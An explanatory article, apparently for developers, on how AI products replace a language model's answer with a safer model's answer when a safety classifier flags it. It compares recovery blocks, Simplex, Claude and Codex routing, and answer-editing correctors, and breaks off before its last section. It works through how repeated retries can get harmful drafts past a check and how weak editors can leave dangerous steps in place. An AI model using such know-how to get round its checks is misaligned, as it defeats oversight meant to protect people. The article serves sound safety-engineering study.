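# Substituting a safer model's answer when the primary model's output is rejected

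## Rejected answers and what can replace them

Many AI products place a safety check between a language model and its user. The check is usually a classifier, a smaller AI model that labels the request, the answer, or both as acceptable or unacceptable. When the check rejects either one, the product still has to respond, often with a refusal. With substitution, which developers usually call fallback, the product instead sends an answer from a second model that the developer considers safer.

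The *primary model* normally answers. A *check* accepts or rejects its output, and each rejection is a *flag*. After a flag, the *substitute model* answers instead. For example, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5 was the primary model, a set of classifiers was the check, and Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, was the substitute.

### One request from start to finish

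Suppose a hospital network administrator asks a model why a known flaw in a file server lets outsiders run commands on it, and how to confirm that last week's patch fixed it. The system checks both the request and the model's answer.

1. A check on requests reads the question before the primary model writes anything. If it flags the question, the system skips to step 4.
2. The primary model drafts an answer, and the system holds the draft back.
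3. A check on answers reads the question and the draft together and produces a score, say between 0 and 1, for how likely the draft is to help someone do harm. If the score falls below a fixed threshold, the draft goes to the administrator and the process ends.
4. After a flag, the system discards any draft and passes the original question to the substitute model.
5. The substitute's answer goes to the administrator, with or without a notice that a different model wrote it.

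A product can run just one of the two checks, and it may or may not check the substitute's answer. The administrator's question is harmless, but it shares most of its vocabulary with an attacker's. If it scored 0.6 against a threshold of 0.5, it would go to the substitute, which might explain the flaw correctly but be vaguer about how to test the patch.

### What can follow a flag

Refusal is the easiest response to produce, and the most common. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out that existing guardrails for language models mostly detect trouble and then stop, without settling what the system should do instead. Stopping is not always safe. In their example, an AI agent is driving a car toward an obstacle at speed, and refusing to steer causes a crash. The stakes are lower in an ordinary chat, but a person with a harmless question still gets no answer.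 Anthropic gave this as its reason for falling back to Opus 4.8, calling the fallback "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

The system can also give the same model another try. *CAX-Agent* (2026) describes an example from engineering, where a language model writes scripts for a simulation program. When a simulation fails, the surrounding software forces up to three more attempts and instructs the model to read the error log each time. Retrying makes sense there, because the log describes the fault and a broken script rarely runs by luck. A safety check is easier to pass by luck. If it misses 5% of harmful drafts, and the model writes a fresh harmful draft each time, four attempts get at least one past the check with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. (That assumes independent misses. Real misses probably cluster on particular requests, so the true figure would be lower.)

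Editing keeps the rejected draft and has a second model correct it. Another option is to hand the case to a person. This is one kind of *deferral*, which means passing a case to a person or model likely to handle it better. *CAX-Agent* uses deferral between models. A small local model writes the first version of a script, and a more capable external model repairs it when necessary. Safety substitution tends to go the other way, from the stronger model to a weaker one, so even when it works as intended, some users get a worse answer than the primary model would have given them. The *usefulness loss* is the size of that drop across all requests.

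### Why most flags can be false

How many users this affects depends on how often the check makes two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a flag on something harmless, and a *missed harm* is a harmful request or answer that gets through. In an invented example, 100 out of 10,000 requests are harmful. The check catches 95 of those and also flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
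|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

This check gets about 98% of its decisions right, and yet 198 of its 293 flags, or 68%, fall on harmless requests. The cause is the *base rate*, the share of all requests that are harmful. Two percent of a very large group is more people than 95% of a very small one. Write $p$ for the base rate, $r$ for the share of harmful requests that the check catches and $q$ for the share of harmless ones that it flags. Then

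$$\text{harmless share of flags} = \frac{q(1-p)}{q(1-p) + rp}$$

With the same check, about 95% of flags are false when 10 in 10,000 requests are harmful, and about 16% are false when 1,000 are. How likely a flag is to be correct therefore depends on how common harmful requests are, as well as on the quality of the check. A check that performs well on a test set where half the requests are harmful can produce mostly false flags in ordinary use.

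Developers can trade missed harmful requests against false flags by moving the threshold. Suppose a lower threshold catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests but flags 5% of the harmless ones. The check now misses one harmful request instead of five, and 83% of its 594 flags are false. Suppose instead that a higher threshold catches 80 harmful requests and flags only 0.5% of the harmless ones. The check then misses 20 harmful requests, and 38% of its roughly 130 flags are false. Some developers deliberately set the threshold low and accept flags on a *safety margin*, a band of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic said at the Fable 5 launch that it had deliberately tuned its checks to be cautious and that they were "still stricter than would be ideal".

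Substitution affects only the 293 flagged requests. It is plainly better than refusal for the 198 harmless ones, because those people get an answer. The people who sent the 95 harmful ones get an answer too, so there substitution is no better than refusal and possibly worse. That is acceptable only if the substitute's answer gives little real help. The five harmful requests that the check missed still go to the primary model. Human review is hard to use as the general response because of the check's *trigger rate*, the share of requests it flags. The rate is 2.9% in this example, so a service with a million requests a day would need people to look at 29,300 of them.

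### Recovery blocks

Engineers were putting a plain, trusted component behind a better but less trusted one decades before language models. *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) traces one version, the recovery block, to a 1975 paper from Brian Randell's group at Newcastle. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), a reprint of that paper, explains that the target was leftover software design errors as well as hardware failures. A spare copy of the same program would contain the same design errors, so the spare has to be a different program.

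Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, sets out the procedure:

1. The system records enough of its current state to be able to return to it.
2. The primary routine runs.
3. An acceptance test examines the result. If the result passes, the program carries on and the spare routines never run.
4. If the result fails, or the routine crashes or runs out of time, the system restores the recorded state and runs an alternate routine, which faces the same test.
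5. If every alternate fails, the block reports an error to the larger program around it.

The acceptance test does not have to establish that the result is correct. Melliar-Smith's example is a sorting program whose test confirms that the list is in order and that its sum has not changed. This takes less computation than confirming that every original item is still there, but a faulty routine that turned 3, 1, 2 into 2, 2, 2 would pass. Melliar-Smith also notes that a log of failures helps engineers find results that the test rejected needlessly, while results that it wrongly accepted are harder to find. A check on a language model has the same problem, because people complain about false positives, while a missed harm may leave no trace in the log.

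The report includes a small probability model in which $f$ is the chance that a routine makes an error and $g$ is the chance that the test misses it. For a single block with at least one alternate, the chance of an undetected error is roughly $fg$, compared with $f$ for a program without the block. If a routine makes an error once in 1,000 runs and the test misses 5% of errors, the rate drops to 1 in 20,000. Adding further alternates hardly changes this, so the quality of the test matters much more than the number of alternates.

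That result assumes that the routines and the test fail independently. A misunderstanding in the original design can affect all of them together, and the block does not protect against that. If such shared faults occur at rate $F$, the total rate of errors that get through is about $fg + F$. In the same example, if $F$ is 1 in 10,000, shared faults account for two thirds of those errors. Melliar-Smith concluded that recovery blocks could not by themselves make flight-control software reliable enough. The report did recommend them for the narrower purpose of letting engineers install improved versions as the primary while keeping an old, thoroughly validated routine and its test in place. It adds that earlier releases are a plentiful source of alternates. A developer that uses an established model as the fallback for a new one is doing something similar, though without the thorough validation.

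### The Simplex architecture

The other ancestor is the Simplex architecture from control engineering. Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) describes it as a design in which a simple controller takes over from a high-performance one when safety requires it. "Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture" (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) had already presented the design as a way to change control software while the system runs. Crenshaw's "Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis" (2008) summarizes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

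Recovery blocks test an output before anyone uses it. Sha (2008) explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that this is often impossible with a controller, because there may be no way to tell whether a given command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the machine would still be recoverable after the command. If it would, Simplex accepts the command without knowing whether it is correct. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller for normal use and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

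The steps are these:

1. Engineers write down the limits that the machine must never exceed. States within those limits are *admissible*.
2. They build the simple controller and calculate its *recoverable region*, the admissible states from which it can keep the machine within limits from then on.
3. In operation, the high-performance controller proposes a command, and a decision module works out whether the machine would stay inside the region.
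4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the simple controller takes over.
5. When the machine has recovered, the decision module can hand control back.

The recoverable region is smaller than the set of admissible states. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it has broken no rule, but no controller can prevent the crash. A car with constant braking $a$, speed $v$ and distance $d$ to the wall can still stop if $d \geq v^2/2a$. At 100 miles per hour, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 125 metres. Real designs switch somewhat earlier. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common technique, which shrinks the region by a margin based on how fast the state can change within one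 time step.

For more complicated machines, engineers can often still compute a region by finding the largest ellipsoid that lies within the limits and that the machine will not leave under the simple controller once it is inside. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's article, describes this method.

Hobbs and colleagues also describe how a related system rescued a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system automatically detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller was a human, but the monitor needed a model of only the aircraft and the terrain, not the pilot.

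### No comparable boundary for text

That last property is attractive to anyone deploying language models, whose inner workings are also hard to verify. But the car's monitor can use distance and speed, and nobody knows of equivalent quantities for an answer about a virus or a server flaw. Whether such an answer does harm depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which covers AI agents that manage cloud infrastructure, similarly contrasts conventional safety shields, which enforce formal limits on a system's state, with judgements about meaning, which remain probabilistic and depend on calibration. *ADMITBench* (2026) borrows the separation between an untrusted model and an independent evaluator to test industrial advice, but disclaims the formal guarantees that verified versions provide. How to adapt these methods to language-model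 agents is still an open question, according to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026). There is also a theoretical obstacle. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that for some specially constructed models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

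Pandya and colleagues get closest to a Simplex-style boundary. They define failure as an outcome in the world, such as a collision or a bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living, and give each state $s$ a signed distance $\ell(s)$ from failure. The value of a starting point is then the closest approach to failure under the best possible behaviour:

$$V = \max_{\text{policy}} \; \min_{t} \; \ell(s_t)$$

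States with $V \geq 0$ are safe. The researchers cannot calculate $V$ exactly, so they train a model to estimate it, along with a fallback policy that steers away from failure. In simulated driving and online shopping, this worked better than blocking alone. However, the boundary between safe and unsafe states is only an estimate. The method also needs a measurable outcome, such as a shopping agent's bank balance, but the developer never learns the outcome of most chat answers.

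The guarantee has conditions even in engineering. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) shows that physical damage can change how a machine behaves and so invalidate the region that engineers calculated for it. Similarly, a check on a language model that has a 95% catch rate with one primary model may not keep that rate when the developer replaces the model. Ideally the safety argument would depend only on the check and so still hold after the replacement, but *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for this.

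The substitute also differs from Simplex's simple controller, which engineers can verify and whose region describes what it will do. The substitute is another large language model and sometimes gives harmful answers. If it closely resembles the primary model, the two may share some failures of the kind that Melliar-Smith's alternates could not fix.

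## Replacing the whole answer

Some Anthropic and OpenAI products respond to a flag by sending the same request to a different model. They follow the basic procedure in the hospital example, but the details vary. A switch can last for a single message or apply to a user's account for days, and part of the rejected answer sometimes stays on the screen.

### Claude's apps switch automatically

Suppose the hospital administrator selects Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, in the Claude app and types the question about the file server. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic can offer it to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos.

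Classifiers check every request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that they review memory, files, web search results and content from connected services as well as the question. A server log that the administrator attached could therefore cause a flag even if the question alone would not.

After a flag, the app does the following:

1. It runs the blocked request again on an Opus model, in the same conversation.
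2. It shows a notice that the model has switched, and labels the new answer with the name of the model that wrote it.
3. It leaves the model picker on Opus for the rest of the conversation. The administrator can change it back at any time.

If a user switches back to Fable, the same check may flag the original question again because it is still part of the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing that message before switching back. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and the user can either reword the message for Fable or send it unchanged to a less capable model.

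### The substitute depends on the subject

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications sent requests flagged for cybersecurity to Opus 4.8 and those flagged for biology to Opus 5.

Opus 5 is the stronger of the two, but it does not get the cybersecurity questions as well, probably because it has a cybersecurity fallback of its own. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that requests for exploits, penetration testing or vulnerability scans of compiled programs can make Opus 5 fall back to Opus 4.8. If Fable sent its flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 5, many of them would presumably have to be handed over again. In biology, Anthropic judged Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that most worry the company, and gave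 it safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8. Opus 5 therefore has no biology fallback and can substitute for Fable on those questions.

The newer Opus 5.5 is a primary model with substitutes of its own:

| Primary model | Cybersecurity flag | Biology flag | Flag on developing frontier language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
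| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

The last column covers a narrow set of tasks, such as writing low-level code for certain AI chips. Anthropic at first limited Fable's help with these tasks without telling the user. After an outcry that the software developer Simon Willison described in June 2026, Anthropic switched to visible fallback and revised the model's system card (its published safety documentation) to match.

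Anthropic blocks one kind of flagged request to the Opus models instead of substituting another model's answer. These requests are attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning, which could help a competitor train a copy. Switching to a second Claude model would not solve the problem, since Anthropic presumably wants to protect that model's reasoning too.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, says that the company sets safeguards for each model and each policy category according to what the model can do. A model that is an acceptable substitute in one subject can therefore need a substitute itself in another.

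### Developers have to ask for a substitute

Companies that build their own software on Claude use its programming interface (API), where the default is to refuse rather than fall back to another model. The guide covers models up to Fable 5.1, but Anthropic also tells developers that they must configure fallback themselves for Fable 5.2.

Without that configuration, a flagged request still returns HTTP status code 200, which means success, but the field that gives the reason the model stopped contains the word "refusal". Another field gives the category, which can be cybersecurity, biology, frontier model development, extraction of reasoning, or a general category for other harms. This field can also be blank.

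Developers can get a substitute answer in three ways. Anthropic's servers can make the second attempt within the same call, a feature still in beta. Anthropic's software development kit can make it from the developer's side, on any platform. Developers can also write the retry themselves.

Developers who use the server-side version must also decide who picks the substitute. They can let Anthropic choose based on the category of the flag. Changes to Anthropic's recommendations then apply automatically, but developers cannot look up the routing in advance because Anthropic does not publish it for each model. Or they can name up to three models for the system to try in order, which a company that has tested its product only with Opus 4.8 has good reason to do. Each named model must be on the list of permitted substitutes for the primary model and must support every feature the request uses.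 If a named model lacks one of those features, the API, with few exceptions, rejects the request at the start, even if it would not have needed a substitute.

If the administrator's question came through a hospital's own software, set to fall back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, a flag before any output would lead to these steps:

1. Fable 5 declines and has written nothing.
2. Anthropic's servers run the same request on Opus 4.8.
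3. The software receives one response, and its model field names Opus 4.8.
4. A marker at the start of the content records which model declined, which one took over and the category of the flag.
5. A usage record lists both attempts.

Opus 4.8 gets the question as the administrator wrote it, with no earlier draft to deal with. The drawback is that the administrator waits for both attempts before the first word appears.

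### A flag in mid-answer

Replacing the answer is more complicated when the flag comes after the primary model has started writing. Many products *stream* their answers, which means they display the text as the model produces it. The system in the hospital example held back the draft until the check had finished, but a streaming system has already shown the user some of the draft by the time it is flagged.

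Suppose a classifier flags Fable 5's answer after the model has written two paragraphs on how the flaw works and started explaining how to test the patch. How the hospital's software can handle this depends on whether it streams the answer.

With streaming, the two paragraphs stay in the administrator's answer. The API closes Fable's text block, inserts the marker, and has Opus 4.8 continue from that point. Opus receives the text of the partial answer but none of its other contents, such as Fable's reasoning or its calls to outside tools.

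Without streaming, the API drops the two paragraphs from the response, and Opus 4.8 writes the administrator's entire answer without seeing them. Fable's attempt appears only in the usage record, and its output still counts toward the bill.

Only the non-streaming version replaces the whole answer. Streaming is smoother for the reader, but the user has already received whatever Fable wrote before the flag, possibly including the passage that caused it. The substitute also works from text that a more capable model began. These problems are minor if the classifier flags the answer after one sentence, but a flag near the end of a long technical answer comes too late to prevent much.

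Anthropic tells developers to treat partial text as incomplete and discard it if a refusal arrives mid-answer. With server-side fallback and streaming, however, it says that any text the software has already received remains valid. The second rule is convenient for developers, but it means that whether the same partial text is valid depends on whether a substitute follows.

Streaming also makes it harder to tell which model wrote which part of an answer. The first event in a stream names the model, and in a mid-answer handover the API sends that event before the switch. Software that reads only this event would attribute the whole answer to Fable. To attribute the answer correctly, the software has to read the marker at the point of the handover or the usage record at the end.

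### What gets lost in the handover

The substitute often starts with less information than the primary model had. Fable models reason before and between the visible parts of their answers, and the API stores this reasoning in separate blocks that most other models cannot read. For example, only Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 can read reasoning from Fable 5.1, so the API removes it when an Opus model takes over. This hardly matters in a short chat, because the visible text contains most of what the substitute needs. But Fable may have worked out during a long programming task why three approaches would fail, and Opus may have to work that out again.

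After a mid-answer handover, the developer's software also has to edit the conversation before sending it back to the API for the next turn. It keeps the text but removes the reasoning from before the handover and any request by the first model to use one of the developer's own tools. It must leave the marker exactly where it was. The API rejects the request if the marker is missing or has moved and there is reasoning on both sides of the handover.

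In recovery blocks, the system restored its recorded state before running an alternate routine. Claude's fallback cleans up the conversation but does not undo what an agent has done outside it. If Fable deletes a file in the first turn and a check flags the fourth, Opus takes over with the file gone and without Fable's reasons for deleting it. Developers who want rollback have to build it themselves, for example by saving a copy of the files before each step.

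### When the substitute also declines

The substitute model has its own checks, which can also flag the request. In the apps, the user can then edit the message and try again. People who do legitimate security work can apply to a verification program that loosens some of the restrictions.

In the API, if the first substitute refuses, the request passes to the next model on the developer's list. If every model declines, the developer receives the last model's refusal. A list of three probably helps less than its length suggests, because a third Claude model is likely to decline a request that two others have declined.

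If the substitute is overloaded, or the developer has reached the rate limit for it, the API skips the attempt and returns the earlier refusal. It may also name a model the developer can try directly. Only a flag triggers the fallback, so it does not protect against outages. If the primary model is overloaded, the developer gets an ordinary error.

Developers therefore have to reserve enough capacity on a model they may rarely choose to use. The 29,300 daily flags in the earlier invented example average about 20 a minute. If the developer could send the substitute only 10 requests a minute, about half of those users would still get a refusal, and more would at busy times.

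### Why later turns stay with the substitute

A language model does not remember earlier turns, so the software resends the whole conversation with each new message, including the text that caused the first flag. If the primary model tried again on every turn, it would often trigger the same flag, and the user would have to wait through each failed attempt.

Anthropic avoids this with what it calls sticky routing. After a fallback, its servers record which model answered and a *hash* of the conversation so far, a short code computed from the text. They do not store the text itself for this purpose. When a later request continues that conversation and has fallback configured, it goes straight to the substitute. The record lasts for about an hour, and Anthropic does not guarantee the routing, so a request may go to the primary model again at any time. The software kit similarly keeps its own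 record of the model that accepted.

This saves time and money when the flag was correct, or when the conversation stays on the same sensitive subject. It is less attractive after a false positive. If the administrator's second message is mistakenly flagged and the next eighteen are about scheduling staff, a weaker model may answer all eighteen.

A simple model shows how quickly this can add up. Let a conversation have $n$ turns, let each turn that reaches the primary model have an independent chance $q$ of a flag, and let the substitute write everything from the first flag onward. The primary model writes turn $k$ only if none of the first $k$ turns drew a flag, which has probability $(1-q)^k$. The expected share of answers by the substitute is then

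$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-q)^k$$

If each answer has a 1% chance of being flagged and a flag switches the rest of the conversation to the substitute, the substitute writes about 9.9% of all answers in 20-turn conversations. If the system returns to the primary model after each replacement, the substitute writes 1%. The trigger rate is similar in both cases. It is 1% when the system returns to the primary model and about 0.9% with the lasting switch, which allows at most one flag per conversation.

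The true gap is probably smaller, because flags tend to cluster in conversations about sensitive subjects, where returning to the primary model would only trigger another flag. App users can also switch back manually. Still, a developer who knows only how often flags occur could badly underestimate how many answers come from the weaker model.

Sticky turns make counting harder still. No model declines on a sticky turn, so the response lacks the marker found on the turn that started it. Software has to look for the substitute's name in the model field and the usage record.

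### How fallback fails in practice

Anthropic's guide for developers lists common mistakes, most of which arise because fallback applies to a single request, while an AI product may make dozens of requests to answer one question.

Fallback configured for a lead agent may not cover its *subagents*, which are separate model sessions that each do one piece of the job. Many subagents work through model calls made while a tool is running, and the lead agent's fallback setting does not extend to those calls. Suppose a lead agent reviewing a hospital's network software divides the work among ten such subagents. If the checks flag three of them, those three return refusals. The lead agent may then write its report from the other seven, and nobody would know that part of the software went unreviewed unless the report mentioned it.

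Error handling can cause the same problem. Software often uses separate code to resend requests that fail for ordinary reasons, and that code may leave out the fallback setting. Anthropic advises putting the setting on every request and warns against controlling fallback through a shared switch, which can get out of step with the requests it is supposed to cover. It also advises giving each request its own retry budget, because one turn can produce several refusals and a budget for the whole turn may run out.

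Server-side fallback does not work for batches, where a developer submits many requests at once and collects the results later. The developer has to pick out the refusals and resubmit them to another model. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the current models, also lacks server-side fallback.

These failures are easy to miss because a refusal counts as a successful web request, so monitoring tools that look for error codes don't detect it. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and substituted answers separately and raising an alarm when the two counts diverge. Sticky routing can hide a divergence because a sticky turn adds a substituted answer without adding a refusal. If nobody retried 50 refusals, for example, 50 sticky turns could make the counts match again. Developers would do better to compare only the turns on which a model declined.

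### ChatGPT's switch for sensitive conversations

OpenAI has tried several designs, the earliest of which switched models mainly because of a conversation's topic rather than because an answer had been rejected. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied to strong reactions from users of GPT-4o, an older model, by describing a test of a "safety routing system" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT might switch mid-conversation to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, which OpenAI had designed to handle such moments with extra care.

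The topic caused the switch, whether or not the first model had written anything unacceptable. The substitute was newer than GPT-4o, and OpenAI chose it expecting a better answer. This variant is therefore closer to deferral than to Claude's fallback, where the user gets a less capable model because the primary one is too capable for the request.

The switch was temporary and applied to each message separately. Someone who mentioned a bereavement and then asked for a recipe could get GPT-5 for the first message and GPT-4o for the second. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

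### Codex reroutes requests to an older model

The second design appeared in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and is much closer to Claude's. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The label applies to a model that could remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that the company had no definitive proof that the model was this capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's tests.

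OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced classifiers that would look for signs of suspicious activity, and warned that people doing legitimate security work might be affected. What happened after a flag is clearest from a secondhand account. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, relies on OpenAI's developer documentation and describes three layers:

1. The model itself refuses clearly malicious requests, because OpenAI trained it to.
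2. Classifiers watch the conversation. If they find signs of high risk, the whole request goes to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity.
3. Repeated flags can lead to a restriction on the account. Every request then goes to GPT-5.2 until the restriction ends or the user gains approval through Trusted Access, OpenAI's program for verified security professionals.

Codex showed a notice when it rerouted a request, and the model field in its logs recorded the change. The fallback model, GPT-5.2, answered more slowly and was worse at programming. It was also stricter about security-related requests, so it refused some rerouted users whose work was legitimate.

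The third layer goes further than anything in Claude's fallback. Claude's switch applies only to the current conversation, so a user can avoid it by starting a new one. A Codex user with a restricted account gets GPT-5.2 for everything, including work that no classifier would flag. This makes sense if repeated flags are good evidence of a person's intentions, but they are weaker evidence if the classifier keeps flagging the same kind of harmless work. Vaughan lists login code, network protocols and security tests among the common causes of false positives, and a developer who maintains a login system may work on such code every day.

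### An offer to retry with a faster model

By June 2026 OpenAI had a third design for its GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI explains in a help article that some requests about cybersecurity or biology now set off an additional automated check. While it runs, Codex tells the user that the answer may take longer and can offer a retry with a faster but less capable model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The user then has a choice:

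- Wait for the check. If the answer passes, the original model's response continues. If it fails, the user sees a message that the content cannot be shown.
- Accept the offer. Luna, which does not use the additional check, receives the same request.

In this design, OpenAI offers the substitute before the check has reached a decision. A person with a harmless question can wait and keep the stronger model's answer, which neither Claude's fallback nor the earlier Codex design allows. The design is weaker once the check has rejected an answer. OpenAI then suggests narrowing the request and trying again. It directs people whose legitimate requests are repeatedly blocked to its support team, and eligible professionals can apply for Trusted Access.

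If many risky requests come from one account in a short time, OpenAI may temporarily run the additional check on everything that the user sends to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. New flags can extend this period. The user has to wait longer but, unlike under the earlier restriction, may keep the better model.

Accounts conflict on whether Codex reroutes high-risk requests from GPT-5.6 to an older model. In July 2026, Vaughan (2026) still described Codex as sending such requests from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.2. OpenAI does not mention this step in its help article, and says there that Codex will not silently change models through the retry control. OpenAI's description is better evidence of how GPT-5.6 was meant to work, but its promise covers only the retry control and does not exclude rerouting elsewhere in the system.

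### OpenAI's GPT-6 models

OpenAI's developer documentation does not mention a substitute model for its specialist security models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, and rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", the level above High. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, the API returns an error and OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access. The restriction can apply to one user if the developer has given each user a separate identifier, and otherwise to the developer's whole organization. OpenAI can also block individual requests from customers whose data it does not retain, sometimes partway through a streamed answer.

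Refusal is easier to defend here than in a general chat product. People must apply for these models, and they do so because they need the full capability, so a weaker model's answer might be of little use to them. According to the same documentation, Codex has different safeguards. It is unclear whether the offer of a faster model carried over to the general GPT-6 models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November 2026, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's protections.

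The main variants compare as follows:

| Product | What triggers the switch | Who chooses the substitute | How long the switch lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude apps | A flag by a classifier | Anthropic, according to the subject | The rest of the conversation, unless the user switches back |
| Claude API, server-side | A flag, if the developer has configured fallback | Anthropic, or the developer from a permitted list | About an hour within the same conversation |
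| ChatGPT, September 2025 | A sensitive or emotional topic | OpenAI | One message at a time |
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | Signs of high-risk cyber activity | OpenAI | One request, or all requests after repeated flags |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | The user accepts a retry during an additional check | OpenAI names the model and the user decides whether to use it | The retried request |

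## Editing the answer instead of discarding it

With editing, the second model receives the rejected draft as well as the request, and returns a corrected version. If the draft in the hospital example were two pages long and one paragraph caused the flag, the administrator could still get most of the draft.

*FactCorrector* (2026), which deals with factual errors, sets out the general form. A primary model turns a question $x$ into a draft $y$. A critic produces feedback $c$ on the draft, which can be as little as "good" or "bad". A refining model $R$ then writes the new answer from all three:

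$$y_{\text{new}} = R(x, y, c)$$

In full replacement, the substitute works from $x$ alone. (After a mid-answer handover, Opus continues Fable's partial text instead of correcting it.)

Self-correction is like editing, except that the primary model repairs its own answer. In *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025), for instance, the system interrupts the model when its answer becomes harmful and prompts it to repair what it has written so far. This needs no second model, but whatever led the model to write a harmful passage may also keep it from recognising the harm.

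A developer can also train the primary model to give a safe partial answer itself, so that its draft doesn't need editing. *SHARD* (2026) assumes that the user means well, rewords a risky request into one that a model can answer safely, and uses the results for training.

| Method | Who writes the final answer | What that model works from |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A second model | The request |
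| Editing | A second model | The request and the rejected draft |
| Self-correction | The primary model | The request and its own rejected draft |
| Training for safe partial answers | The primary model | The request |

### Missed faults stay in the answer

An editor changes only the passages it identifies as faulty, so it preserves the stronger model's good work along with any fault it fails to recognise. Suppose a draft contains $n$ harmful passages and the editor catches each one with probability $d$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is $1 - d^n$. For an editor that catches 90%, this is 10% with one harmful passage and 41% with five. Replacing the whole answer removes all five, including any the editor would have missed, although the substitute may introduce faults of its own.

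Editing also has a problem when the developer is worried about misuse, because the stronger model's good work may be exactly what the developer wants to withhold. Suppose Fable drafts an answer about a virus, and a weaker editor deletes the three steps it recognises as dangerous but leaves a fourth that looks routine. That fourth step is the one an attacker could not have worked out alone, and a weaker substitute starting from the question probably could not have supplied it. This may be one reason the Claude and Codex fallbacks generally start over.

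### How Aligner learned to correct

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small models to correct the answers of larger ones. These models are now old, but few later correctors have such a detailed public record.

The Peking University team collected about 27,000 questions and had several open models answer them. Filtering left 57,000 question-answer pairs. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators then revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest. The humans wrote about 27% of the corrections. They first wrote a harmless answer, then a correction that also took helpfulness into account. Answers that already met the standard stayed as they were. The main training set had 50,000 examples.

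Each example consists of a question $x$, an original answer $y_o$ and a corrected answer $y_c$. The corrector $\mu_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable weights, learns to give the corrected answer a high probability when it is shown the other two. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\right]$$

To see why this should improve the combined system, let $\pi$ be the primary model and $\pi'$ the primary model followed by the corrector. The combined system can reach $y_c$ by way of any draft $y$, so

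$$\pi'(y_c \mid x) = \sum_{y} \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y, x)\,\pi(y \mid x) \;\geq\; \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\,\pi(y_o \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is one term of the sum, so it cannot exceed the total. Raising $\mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)$ therefore raises a lower bound on how often the pair produces the good answer. The other factor, $\pi(y_o \mid x)$, does not depend on $\phi$, so training does not require access to the primary model's weights. A developer can train one corrector and attach it to any model that produces text.

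Before the main training, the researchers trained the corrector on part of the data just to copy the original answer. This warm-up improved the final results, presumably because it made leaving the text unchanged the starting point. They also found a pattern in the corrector's internal activity that controls how much it edits. Artificially strengthening this pattern increased the amount of editing almost linearly. In principle, a developer could use this to set how much of a draft to keep.

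### What Aligner achieved

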